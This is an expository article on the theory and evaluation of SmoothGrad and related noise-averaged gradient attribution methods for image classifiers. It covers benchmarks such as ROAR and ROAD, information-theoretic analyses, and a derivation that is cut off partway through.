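# The theoretical basis of SmoothGrad and other sampling-based explanations, and attempts to ground them in information theory

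## Explaining a classifier by averaging gradients over noisy inputs

SmoothGrad is a technique for explaining why a neural network assigned a particular class to an input, such as the label "gazelle" to a photograph. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, computes how sensitive the class score is to every pixel in each copy, and averages the results into a picture that marks some pixels as more important than others. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues at Google introduced it in the paper *SmoothGrad* (2017). Two closely related methods are SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of the sensitivities, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. Researchers call all three sampling-based methods because they use random samples drawn near the input.

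The resulting pictures look cleaner than those made without noise, and some of the variants score well on benchmarks. It is much less clear what the numbers measure, or why a large number should indicate importance. Several researchers have tried to answer these questions, including one group that has used information theory.

### Class scores and input gradients

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers called features, and returns one score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The features are pixel values for an image, and usually the coordinates of word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a network, for a text.

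Most networks compute their scores in two stages. The last layer produces unbounded numbers z₁, …, zₘ, called logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

With two classes, cat and dog, logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Logits of 102 and 100 give exactly the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter.

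An attribution map gives each of the d input features a score, intended to explain one output of the model. The simplest kind uses the input gradient. If f(x) is the model's score for the class being explained, the partial derivative gᵢ(x) = ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which f changes as feature i changes and the other features stay fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all d partial derivatives in one backward pass.

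Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated the use of gradients with a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b, where the size of each weight seems a natural measure of how much its pixel matters. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it near a given image by a linear function whose weights are the input gradient. Their map shows, for each pixel, the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels. They also interpreted a large derivative as a sign that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object.

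It makes a difference whether f is a logit or a probability. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, worked out the relation between the two gradients, which for two classes reduces to

∂p₁/∂xᵢ = p₁(1 − p₁)(∂z₁/∂xᵢ − ∂z₂/∂xᵢ)

Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the cat and dog logits at the same rate of 3. The gradient of the cat logit is then 3, and the gradient of the cat probability is 0. Adding the same function of the input to every logit changes the logit gradients but leaves every probability the same, so two networks with identical probabilities can have quite different logit maps. Probability gradients, however, nearly vanish on confident predictions, because they are scaled by the factor p₁(1 − p₁), which is about 0.1 in the cat example but falls to about 0.00005 once the logits differ by ten.

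In a raw two-class map, that factor does not change the ranking of features, since it multiplies every feature's score equally. Lerma and Lucas did not consider averaging over noise, but their formula implies that the factor then differs between noisy copies, so copies on which the network is unsure count for more. They generally favoured probabilities, with exceptions for methods prone to vanishing gradients, and *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) still described the choice between logits and probabilities as debated. Work on noisy gradients is also split. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) differentiated the logit in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, while Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2022) differentiated the probability in *A Functional Information Perspective on Model Interpretation*. Two papers can therefore show SmoothGrad maps of the same network that are computed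 from different functions.

### Why raw gradient maps look noisy

Raw gradient maps of photographs tend to be speckled with bright pixels that look randomly chosen to a human eye. Smilkov and colleagues considered several explanations. The scattered pixels could in fact be central to how the network classifies. The gradient could also be a poor measure of importance, because a feature can saturate the score, so that small changes to the feature have no effect even though it matters a great deal overall. They themselves proposed that the derivative fluctuates sharply over tiny distances, in which case its value at a single point means little.

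They supported this with a plot of derivatives along a straight line from an image x to x + ε, where ε is one random noise image with a standard deviation of 0.01. At each step, they computed the derivative of the class score with respect to the red, green and blue values of a single pixel, and divided each derivative by the largest entry of the gradient to check that the changes were not negligible. The three derivatives changed substantially, even though a human cannot tell the first image from the last and the network classified every image along the way correctly.

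This is unsurprising given the architecture. Many image networks consist largely of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The logits of such a network are typically built from many linear pieces, so the gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at its edge. There is no reason to expect ordinary training to keep these jumps small. However, the plot follows only one pixel of one image along one path, so it illustrates the phenomenon without measuring how common it is.

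A classifier's gradient can swing widely even when its score stays close to a straight line. For example, f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(500x) never departs from the line y = x by more than 0.01, yet its derivative, 1 + 5 cos(500x), ranges from −4 to 6 because differentiation multiplies the ripple's amplitude by its frequency of 500. In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) argued more generally that taking a gradient amplifies the rapidly varying components of a function, which can then dominate the map. They presented this as a further reason for the speckle, separate from earlier accounts of scattered gradients.

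Even so, the ripples may be relevant to the classification. Smilkov and colleagues conceded that they could not determine this in advance, and eight years later *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still described it as unclear whether the noise encodes real features of the learned model or results from limits of the attribution method.

### SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad

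If the derivative at one point is unreliable, an average over nearby points may be more useful. Computing that average exactly is intractable for an input with thousands of features, so SmoothGrad approximates it by sampling:

1. Choose an input x, a class, and the score f of that class.
2. Choose a noise level σ, the standard deviation of the noise, as a fraction of the distance between the smallest and largest input values.
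3. Draw a noise vector ε₁, with an independent Gaussian value for every feature, and add it to x.
4. Compute the input gradient at x + ε₁.
5. Repeat with fresh noise until there are n gradients, then average them feature by feature.

In a formula, with k running from 1 to n:

SmoothGradᵢ(x) = (1/n) Σₖ gᵢ(x + εₖ)

Smilkov and colleagues recommended noise with a σ of 10 to 20% of the input range, or about 25 to 51 for pixel values from 0 to 255. They saw little change in the maps beyond 50 samples. They picked these settings by eye, on the image network Inception v3, and noted that the ideal noise level depends on the image. For photographs, they found maps of the gradients' absolute values clearer, because the derivatives are positive for a white ball on a dark background but negative for a dark ball on a bright one. They also capped values at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels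 can otherwise leave the map almost black.

The plot shows the gradient fluctuating rapidly under much less noise than the paper recommends. If pixel values span an interval of length one, the imperceptible path used noise of 1% of the range, and the recommended noise is ten to twenty times as large. The fluctuation is a reason to average over very short distances, but it does not by itself justify averaging over distances at which the image is visibly grainy.

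The random error of an average over n samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so going from 50 samples to 200 roughly halves it. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) cites a convergence result of this form for SmoothGrad. Extra samples bring the map closer to its limit at the chosen σ, but they don't settle what that limit means. In tests on synthetic images, *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) reports the best results for both SmoothGrad and VarGrad at 300 samples and a noise level of 0.05.

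SmoothGrad-Squared squares each derivative before averaging:

SmoothGrad-Squaredᵢ(x) = (1/n) Σₖ gᵢ(x + εₖ)²

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, described it as an unpublished variant that was the default in the open-source SmoothGrad code. Gat and colleagues later credited it to the 2017 SmoothGrad paper, which, according to Hooker and colleagues, does not describe it.

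VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy derivatives. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, wrote it out as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean:

VarGradᵢ(x) = (1/n) Σₖ gᵢ(x + εₖ)² − [(1/n) Σₖ gᵢ(x + εₖ)]²

The method first appeared in a workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They thanked a colleague, Jaime Smith, for the idea and gave the formula but did not argue for using a variance instead of a mean.

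The choice of summary can reverse the ranking of features. In an invented example with four noisy copies of an input and two features, the derivatives for feature A are 3, −1, 2 and 0, and those for feature B are all 1.5.

| Summary of the noisy derivatives | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (SmoothGrad) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Mean of absolute values | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mean of squares (SmoothGrad-Squared) | 3.5 | 2.25 |
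| Variance (VarGrad) | 2.5 | 0 |

SmoothGrad ranks B first, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad rank A first. The row of absolute values is included because *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, gives the SmoothGrad formula with an absolute value inside the average. The 2017 formula has no absolute value. Taking absolute values after averaging, for display, is a different operation.

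Feature B behaves like any feature of a linear model, whose gradient is the same everywhere. For such a model, SmoothGrad returns the weights, as Adebayo and colleagues pointed out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients, so it returns zero for every feature, however strongly the output depends on it.

### What a theoretical foundation would have to supply

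Smilkov and colleagues called their account a conjecture, said that they had given a plausibility argument for it, and asked for "further evidence and theoretical arguments that support or disconfirm this hypothesis". They also gave another possible explanation, that the maps might look sharper because random noise affects different textures differently.

Researchers have repeatedly complained since then that theory is missing. Seo and colleagues wrote in 2018 that few works had interpreted these methods rigorously, and tried to do so with Taylor series. In 2022 Gat and colleagues wrote that earlier sampling-based methods had "strong empirical results but lack theoretical foundations", and proposed a foundation based on functional entropy, a measure of how much a non-negative function varies under a probability distribution. In a 2024 review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable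 AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that even the definition of importance lacks rigorous mathematical support. In April 2026, *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* called the theory of how input noise passes through specific architectures under-explored.

Seo and colleagues published their analysis of SmoothGrad four years before the 2022 charge, so the charge cannot mean that nobody had studied the method mathematically. "Theoretical foundation" covers at least four separate requirements, and an argument can meet one without addressing the others.

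1. **What quantity does the method estimate?** With enough samples, each score in the map settles on a definite number. A theory should identify that number as some property of the classifier.

2. **Why is that quantity importance?** The difficulty already arises for a linear model. Take f(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ at the input (0, 5). By weight, x₁ comes first, with 3 against −1. By contribution to the score, meaning weight times value, x₂ comes first, with −5 against 0. Smilkov and colleagues thought the product sensible when importance means contribution to the total, but observed that if black has the value 0, a map of products can never highlight a black ball. Wang and colleagues put the problem as one of counting: there are d unknown scores and only one prediction to constrain them. Sarpong and Commey concluded that no attribution method is free of assumptions, so a map has meaning only relative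 to the assumptions behind it.

3. **Which noise should one use?** The noise has a shape as well as a size, and both affect the average. A theory should give a reason for Gaussian noise, for its independence across features, and for a particular σ, other than that the pictures look good.

4. **What observation would show that a map is wrong?** Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye because no ground truth was available. Unless a theory predicts something that could fail to happen, a tidy map has no better claim to be correct than a speckled one.

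Mehrpanah and colleagues offer a useful way to separate these demands. They describe each method as a combination of a noise distribution, an "explainer" (here the gradient) and a summary statistic. SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad use the same noise and gradient and differ only in the summary statistic, so an argument for Gaussian noise, for example, is no reason to prefer one of the three over the others.

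### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

An answer in terms of information needs three standard definitions, and one coin is enough to illustrate them. Entropy measures the uncertainty about a random quantity X. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose somebody watches the toss and reports the result, correctly nine times out of ten. After a report of heads, the probabilities are 0.9 for heads and 0.1 for tails, and the entropy has dropped to 0.469 bits.

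Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution p departs from another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x))

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The divergence of the updated probabilities (0.9, 0.1) from the original (0.5, 0.5) is 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2, or 0.531 bits. In the opposite direction it is 0.737 bits. Because the order of the distributions matters, divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

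Mutual information measures how much knowing one random quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average entropy of X that remains once Y is known. If X is the toss and Y is the report, the mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. It would be 1 bit if the witness were always right and 0 if the witness guessed at random. This figure equals the divergence above because mutual information is the average divergence of the updated distribution from the original one, and both possible reports give the same divergence here. With natural logarithms, which are more common in analysis, the unit is the nat and the same quantity is 0.368 nats.

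All three definitions apply to random quantities. A particular photograph is fixed, and a trained classifier ordinarily returns the same score for it every time, so the score has zero entropy and the pixels can provide no information about it. SmoothGrad adds noise to the input, which makes both the input and the score random. Any amount of information computed this way depends on the chosen noise as well as the classifier.

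## What the evidence for SmoothGrad and its variants shows

The first evidence for SmoothGrad was visual. Smilkov and colleagues looked at maps for a random sample of 200 images and found SmoothGrad consistently more coherent than raw gradients and Integrated Gradients, where a coherent map highlights the object and leaves the background dark. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a straight path from a reference image (often a black one) to the input, then multiplies the result by the difference between the input and the reference. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth to check against, and they did not report for how many of the 200 images SmoothGrad's map was more coherent.

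The SmoothGrad paper also tested whether a map can distinguish two objects in the same image. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, it computed a map for each class, scaled both to run from 0 to 1, and took the difference. SmoothGrad separated the objects better than the other methods, again judged by eye. This is a harder test than coherence, since a method that outlines everything would fail it.

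Neither judgement shows that the network uses the highlighted pixels. If a network recognises gazelles by the savannah behind them, a correct map highlights the grass, but a viewer looking for coherence would count it as a failure. A viewer could also approve a map that does not reflect what the network uses. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces images strikingly similar to some attribution maps.

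They partly explained the resemblance with a very small network, which slides one 3 × 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results. The derivative for a pixel is then the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active ReLU units, out of the nine units around it. In an even patch of the image, these units are all on or all off together, so the derivative is the same across the patch. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and so does the derivative. They applied SmoothGrad and three other methods to such a network with a random filter, and outlines appeared even though the network was untrained.

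### Randomising the network

Adebayo and colleagues therefore proposed two tests that compare maps from different networks instead of relying on a viewer's judgement. In the first, they replace a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and measure how much the maps change. In the second, they shuffle the training labels and train a network until it has memorised them, with over 95% accuracy on the training images but no better than guessing on new ones. They then compare its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a method's maps hardly change, they cannot explain what the network has learned.

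Raw gradients passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works backwards through the ReLU units, failed: its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. SmoothGrad maps changed substantially under shuffled labels, much as raw gradients did. The evidence on the variants is thinner. VarGrad appears only in the appendix figures, without a verdict in the text, and SmoothGrad-Squared was not among the methods tested. VarGrad cannot pass the first test on a linear model, where its map is always zero. (This follows from its formula and is not one of their results.)

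The tests can rule a method out, and their authors presented them as checks to run before using one. A pass means much less. Suppose that someone scrambles every SmoothGrad map with one fixed shuffle of the pixel positions. The scrambled maps are useless as explanations. But the rank correlation between the trained network's map and the random network's map, one of the similarity measures in the paper, stays exactly the same, because the same shuffle applies to both. (This example, too, is a consequence of the definitions and does not come from the paper.)

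Later researchers have nevertheless treated passing such tests as a reason to use a method. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses SmoothGrad to produce target maps on the grounds that it is properly sensitive to the model and the data and brings the maps closer to what people find meaningful.

### Removing pixels and retraining

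Another approach is to delete the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how much the classifier's accuracy falls. But a mostly blank image is unlike the training data, and a network may fail on it for that reason alone. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect. When they deleted a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the initial drop therefore came from unfamiliar inputs rather than lost information.

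Their benchmark, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), builds on this observation:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the average value of each colour channel.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered training images, and average their accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Compare the result with random deletion, and with deletion in the order given by a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector.

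Lower accuracy after removal indicates a better map. A test of the procedure used an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, ranked in the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 uninformative features had been removed.

They also ran the reverse experiment, keeping the highest-ranked pixels and deleting the rest, so higher accuracy is better. The table gives test accuracies in per cent for two of their three datasets, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). With unaltered images, accuracy is 66.7% on Birdsnap and 84.5% on Food-101.

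| Ranking | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Food-101, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, top 10% kept | Food-101, top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.1 | 68.4 | 37.2 | 68.1 |
| Sobel filter | 44.3 | 69.6 | 44.8 | 69.1 |
| Input gradient | 56.1 | 78.4 | 57.5 | 78.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0 | 83.1 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4 | 8.3 | 55.3 | 73.1 |
| VarGrad | 9.2 | 15.7 | 55.0 | 74.2 |

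On the removal test, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad succeeded and SmoothGrad failed. The pattern was the same on ImageNet, where accuracy fell to 11.09% with SmoothGrad-Squared and 10.41% with VarGrad, compared with 63.53% for random deletion. SmoothGrad did worse than random deletion and worse than the raw gradient it is meant to improve. Birdsnap images were still almost as easy to classify after losing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest. It therefore matters a great deal which variant a later paper means when it cites the benchmark success of "SmoothGrad".

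The name SmoothGrad-Squared is ambiguous. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) attributes the method to Hooker and colleagues but defines it as the square of the finished SmoothGrad map, whereas the ROAR result applies only to the average of squares. In the earlier example with four noisy copies, squaring the finished map would lower feature A's score from 3.5 to 1 and leave feature B's at 2.25, reversing their order.

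The keep test reverses the result, with SmoothGrad scoring higher than both variants. Hooker and colleagues put little weight on this test because the methods' scores were close together. But the two halves of the table together show that a model can reach nearly full accuracy with either the top tenth or the bottom tenth of SmoothGrad's pixels, which is odd for a ranking of importance.

The sign of the scores is probably part of the explanation. SmoothGrad scores can be negative, so a ranking from highest to lowest puts strongly negative pixels last, below pixels with no influence. Hooker and colleagues found that removing the signs by squaring a single gradient map before ranking made it slightly better than random. They concluded that squaring alone does not explain the large gains, which appeared only when they also averaged over noisy copies. They left the reason to future work.

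In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) focused their reply to ROAR on the sign of a pixel's score. A pixel can get a negative score for one class because it is stronger evidence for another class that shares the same visual parts. ROAR leaves such a pixel in the image, and the retrained network can learn to use it. They showed that this can happen even to a pixel that raises the correct class's logit. For example, if a pixel adds 0.5 to the logit for "kite" and 1 to the logit of the only other class, a kite probability of 0.5 falls to 0.38.

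Their simplest fix is to rank pixels by the magnitude of their scores. In an example with Integrated Gradients and 90% of the pixels removed, this brought accuracy to 6% below random deletion. However, they prefer keeping the top-ranked pixels to removing them. They argue that a trained network need not use every informative pixel, so a faithful map of that network may give low ranks to pixels that still carry useful information. They also replace full retraining with brief fine-tuning of the original network. The fastest version changes only the final classification layer, which cuts the computation about 100-fold. It also keeps the test closer to the network that the maps are supposed to explain, whereas ROAR's new networks share only that network's architecture.

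The comparison therefore depends on whether pixels are removed or kept. When they are kept, Hooker and colleagues' results favour SmoothGrad over the two variants that made their paper notable. This is weak support for SmoothGrad, though, because the tenth of pixels it ranks lowest does so well.

### When the holes reveal the class

In the ROAR benchmark, the retrained network can use the locations of the removed pixels as well as the pixels that remain. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes this flaw, though it also uses SmoothGrad-Squared as a strong competitor on the benchmark. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) later analyzed the flaw using information theory in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*.

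Let C be the class, M the mask (the record of which pixels are missing) and X′ the altered image. The accuracy that a retrained network can reach depends on I(C; X′), the mutual information between the class and the altered image. The relation is loose, since a given amount of information only sets upper and lower bounds on accuracy, but more information almost always allows more accuracy. The information that X′ and M together carry about C can be added up in two orders:

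I(C; X′, M) = I(C; X′) + I(C; M | X′)

I(C; X′, M) = I(C; M) + I(C; X′ | M)

Here I(C; M | X′) is what the mask adds about the class once the altered image is known. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives

I(C; X′) = I(C; X′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | X′)

The benchmark measures the left-hand side, but it is meant to measure I(C; X′ | M), the class information in the remaining pixels beyond what the mask provides. The other two terms cancel only if the mask's information about the class cannot be recovered from the altered image.

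Rong and colleagues illustrated the danger with a task in which the class is whether an object is on the left or the right. Suppose both classes are equally common and a perfect map covers the object exactly. The surviving pixels then show only background, so I(C; X′ | M) = 0. The mask reveals the side, so I(C; M) = 1 bit. If the hole is filled with flat grey, the network can see the mask in the image, so being given the mask as well adds no information and I(C; M | X′) = 0. The total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy, so the perfect map gets the worst possible score. If the filling blends invisibly into the background, the last term is 1 bit and the total is 0, the correct result.

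In practice, the masks leak a lot of information about the class. Rong and colleagues trained a network to classify images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using the masks alone, without pixel values. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, against 85% for a network that saw the full images. They also trained a network to detect which pixels had been replaced by a constant colour, and it made almost no errors.

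Their fix replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. If some neighbours are also missing, solving a system of linear equations gives all the values at once. Adding a little noise makes the filled pixels harder to recognise.

The new filling changed the ranking. With the constant filling and the most important pixels removed first, plain Integrated Gradients did best, followed by its VarGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and SmoothGrad versions. With the new filling, the SmoothGrad version moved from last to first, followed by plain Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Removing the least important pixels first gave the same order. Across all eight methods, the rank correlation between the two removal orders rose from about zero to 0.61.

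The reversal did not occur in every setting. When the most important pixels were removed first, the SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad versions of Guided Backpropagation were still among the best performers. The ranking of the variants therefore depends on how the removed pixels are filled in and on which method the noise is applied to.

With the new filling, rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely (correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders). Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and called the resulting test remove-and-debias (ROAD), which takes less than 1% of ROAR's computing time. Cai and colleagues object that many attribution methods define importance relative to a particular reference value, such as black, so a test that fills the removed pixels with something else may measure a different kind of importance from the one the map shows.

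### Blurring a map improves its score

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) uses the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, to examine whether a better ROAR score means a more informative attribution map. By this theorem, if B is computed from A without using anything else that depends on Z, B cannot carry more information about Z than A does. Blurring an attribution map, for example, cannot add information about the network.

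They first proved that it need not, with an image of two pixels, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The class is the value of the first pixel. An attribution map ranks the first or the second pixel higher, depending on which one the model relies on, and the two cases are equally likely. Deleting the higher-ranked pixel, by setting it to 0, leaves 0.344 bits of information about the class on average, and the best possible accuracy is 75%. Now process the map in a way that always ranks the first pixel higher, whatever the original map was. The new map carries no information about the model. But deletion now always removes the pixel that determines the class, so no information remains and accuracy falls to 50%, a better score. (Song and colleagues proved the inequality; the figures of 0.344 bits and 75% are calculated here from their example.)

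The example proves only that such a case exists. Had the class been the value of the second pixel, the same processing would have produced the worst score. To see what happens with real images, they blurred attribution maps with two standard filters and ran the benchmarks on three datasets, for nine kinds of map and three deletion levels. That gives 81 comparisons per filter:

| Benchmark | Max-pooling filter lowers accuracy | Gaussian filter lowers accuracy |
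|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

These counts show whether average accuracy rose or fell, not by how much, and the change was sometimes small. Still, blurring helped in almost every case, and the repair by Rong and colleagues did not stop it from helping.

A simpler experiment by Song and colleagues suggests why. On CUB-200, another set of bird photographs, they deleted either random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area. Neither choice depends on the network. With half of each image gone, a network retrained on the altered images reached 71.0% accuracy for scattered pixels and 28.2% for the rectangle. With 90% gone, the figures were 62.0% and 5.3%. Neighbouring pixels are so similar that a network can recover most of what scattered deletions remove, but a solid block removes whole parts of the bird.

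They then compared unblurred maps from different methods by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and is low for smooth, blob-like masks. Smoother masks scored better, and a linear fit of ROAR accuracy to total variation explained 82 to 95% of the variation between methods, depending on the dataset and deletion level.

Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both appeared to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely over the image. In a report published by NeurIPS (2019), a reviewer of their paper also attributed the successful methods' results to removing objects completely, and remarked that the goal of an importance estimate is unclear. Some of the two variants' advantage may therefore come from the shape of their masks. How much is uncertain, because a network that relies on the object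 would also produce a compact mask in the right place. Moving each mask to a random position without changing its shape would help to separate the two explanations.

Blurring also has a reasonable defence. The data processing inequality limits how much information a map carries, but a processed map can still be a better estimate of each pixel's importance. Suppose that the true importance of four neighbouring pixels is 1, 1, 0 and 0, and that a noisy method reports 1.8, 0.1, 0.3 and −0.2. The raw scores rank the third pixel above the second. Averaging within each pair gives 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05, which separates the important pixels from the others. A blurred map can therefore score better because it is more accurate. Song and colleagues claim only that a better score is not, by itself, evidence that a map carries more information about the model, and the random rectangle is strong evidence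 for that claim.

A map gets a better ROAR score when accuracy falls further. If a map covers the object exactly, the visible holes can reveal the class and raise accuracy, but the compact mask also destroys more of the image's content, which lowers accuracy. The score combines these two opposing biases with whatever the map has captured about the network.

### Optimising the score directly

Researchers have not agreed on a successor to ROAR. Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation alongside ROAR scores, while Cai and colleagues recommend keeping pixels and fine-tuning. Many researchers still use insertion and deletion curves, which involve no retraining. A deletion curve tracks the probability of the predicted class as pixels are removed in order of rank, and an insertion curve tracks it as they are added back to a blurred image. A good ranking should produce a small area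 under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a neural network to produce pixel rankings that do well on these curves. During training, their method, Ra-NEM, keeps a random number of top-ranked pixels, replaces the others, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the original classifier's prediction. They scored it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by the insertion area minus the deletion area. Averaged over four classifiers, Ra-NEM scored 0.494, Integrated Gradients 0.374, and raw gradients 0.294. The comparison did not include SmoothGrad.

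Ra-NEM's score still depended on what replaced the deleted pixels. On one classifier, it scored 0.466 with black and 0.261 with a blurred copy of the image, though it outscored both comparison methods with each replacement. Ra-NEM was trained using these same kinds of replacement, so a high score mainly shows that the optimisation worked. Møller and colleagues assume that the curves measure something desirable, and they also report that Ra-NEM's maps are stable under small input changes and sensitive to randomised weights. Cai and colleagues are more sceptical of such scores, citing work by Wang and Wang (2024) in which optimising this kind of test produced deletion sequences that changed the prediction as much as possible without reflecting how the model behaves.

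Møller and colleagues also point out that Ra-NEM's values convey only an order. Removal benchmarks can likewise verify only the order of scores. For example, replacing every score in a SmoothGrad-Squared map with its square root changes the earlier scores of 3.5 and 2.25 to about 1.87 and 1.5, but leaves the order of deletion, and so the benchmark result, unchanged. A good result can show that deleting pixels in a certain order, with a certain filling, hurts classification more than deleting them at random, but not that 3.5 is the right number or that it measures sensitivity, variance or information. The masking experiments that Gat and colleagues offered for their entropy-based scores have the same limit wherever they use only the ranking. Determining what the scores measure requires analyzing the averages mathematically.

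## What the mean, the mean square and the variance of noisy gradients compute

Let ε be a noise vector whose d entries are independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and write E[…] for the average over all such vectors. As the number of samples grows, the scores for feature i approach these limits:

SmoothGrad: E[gᵢ(x + ε)]

SmoothGrad-Squared: E[gᵢ(x + ε)²]

VarGrad: E[gᵢ(x + ε)²] − E[gᵢ(x + ε)]²

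The mean turns out to have a simple interpretation, which the mean square and the variance do not share.

### SmoothGrad is the gradient of a blurred model

Define the blurred model as f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)]. For a photograph, it gives the average class score over all noisy versions of the photograph. To find its slope, increase feature i by a small amount h. Every noisy copy then moves by h as well, so

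[f_σ(x + h eᵢ) − f_σ(x)] / h = E[(f(x + ε + h eᵢ) − f(x + ε)) / h]

where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. As h shrinks, the ratio inside the average tends to the partial derivative at the noisy copy, which gives

∂f_σ/∂xᵢ = E[gᵢ(x + ε)]

The right-hand side is SmoothGrad, so a SmoothGrad map is an ordinary gradient map of a different function, the model blurred by the noise. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) states this as a proposition. *AdaptGrad* (2024) describes the same limit as the model's gradient blurred by the noise, which is equal to the gradient of the blurred model.

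For a single ReLU, f(x) = max(0, x), the raw gradient at x = −1 is 0. The derivative is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so SmoothGrad with σ = 1 is the probability that the noise exceeds 1, which is 0.159. The blurred model has value 0.083 and slope 0.159 at this point.

Moving the limit inside the average requires f to have no jumps. For example, a function that steps from 0 to 1 at x = 0 has a derivative of 0 everywhere else, so SmoothGrad returns 0, but the blurred function has a slope of 0.399 at x = 0 when σ = 1. The scores of a ReLU network have no jumps and a bounded slope, so the identity holds for them. Their gradients do jump, so the corresponding identity fails for second derivatives. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *SmoothHess* that averaging a ReLU network's second derivatives over noisy copies of the input gives zero, even though the blurred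 network is curved. For the single ReLU above, the blurred model's second derivative at −1 is 0.242.

### The slope of the best linear fit

SmoothGrad can also be written without any derivatives. With one feature, let p(t) be the density of the noise. A Gaussian density satisfies p′(t) = −(t/σ²) p(t), so integration by parts gives

E[f′(x + ε)] = ∫ f′(x + t) p(t) dt

= [f(x + t) p(t)] − ∫ f(x + t) p′(t) dt

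= 0 + (1/σ²) ∫ t f(x + t) p(t) dt

= E[ε f(x + ε)] / σ²

The term in square brackets, taken between minus and plus infinity, vanishes because the density falls much faster than a network's score can grow. With many features, the same steps apply to feature i while the others stay fixed, and averaging over the others gives

E[gᵢ(x + ε)] = E[εᵢ f(x + ε)] / σ²

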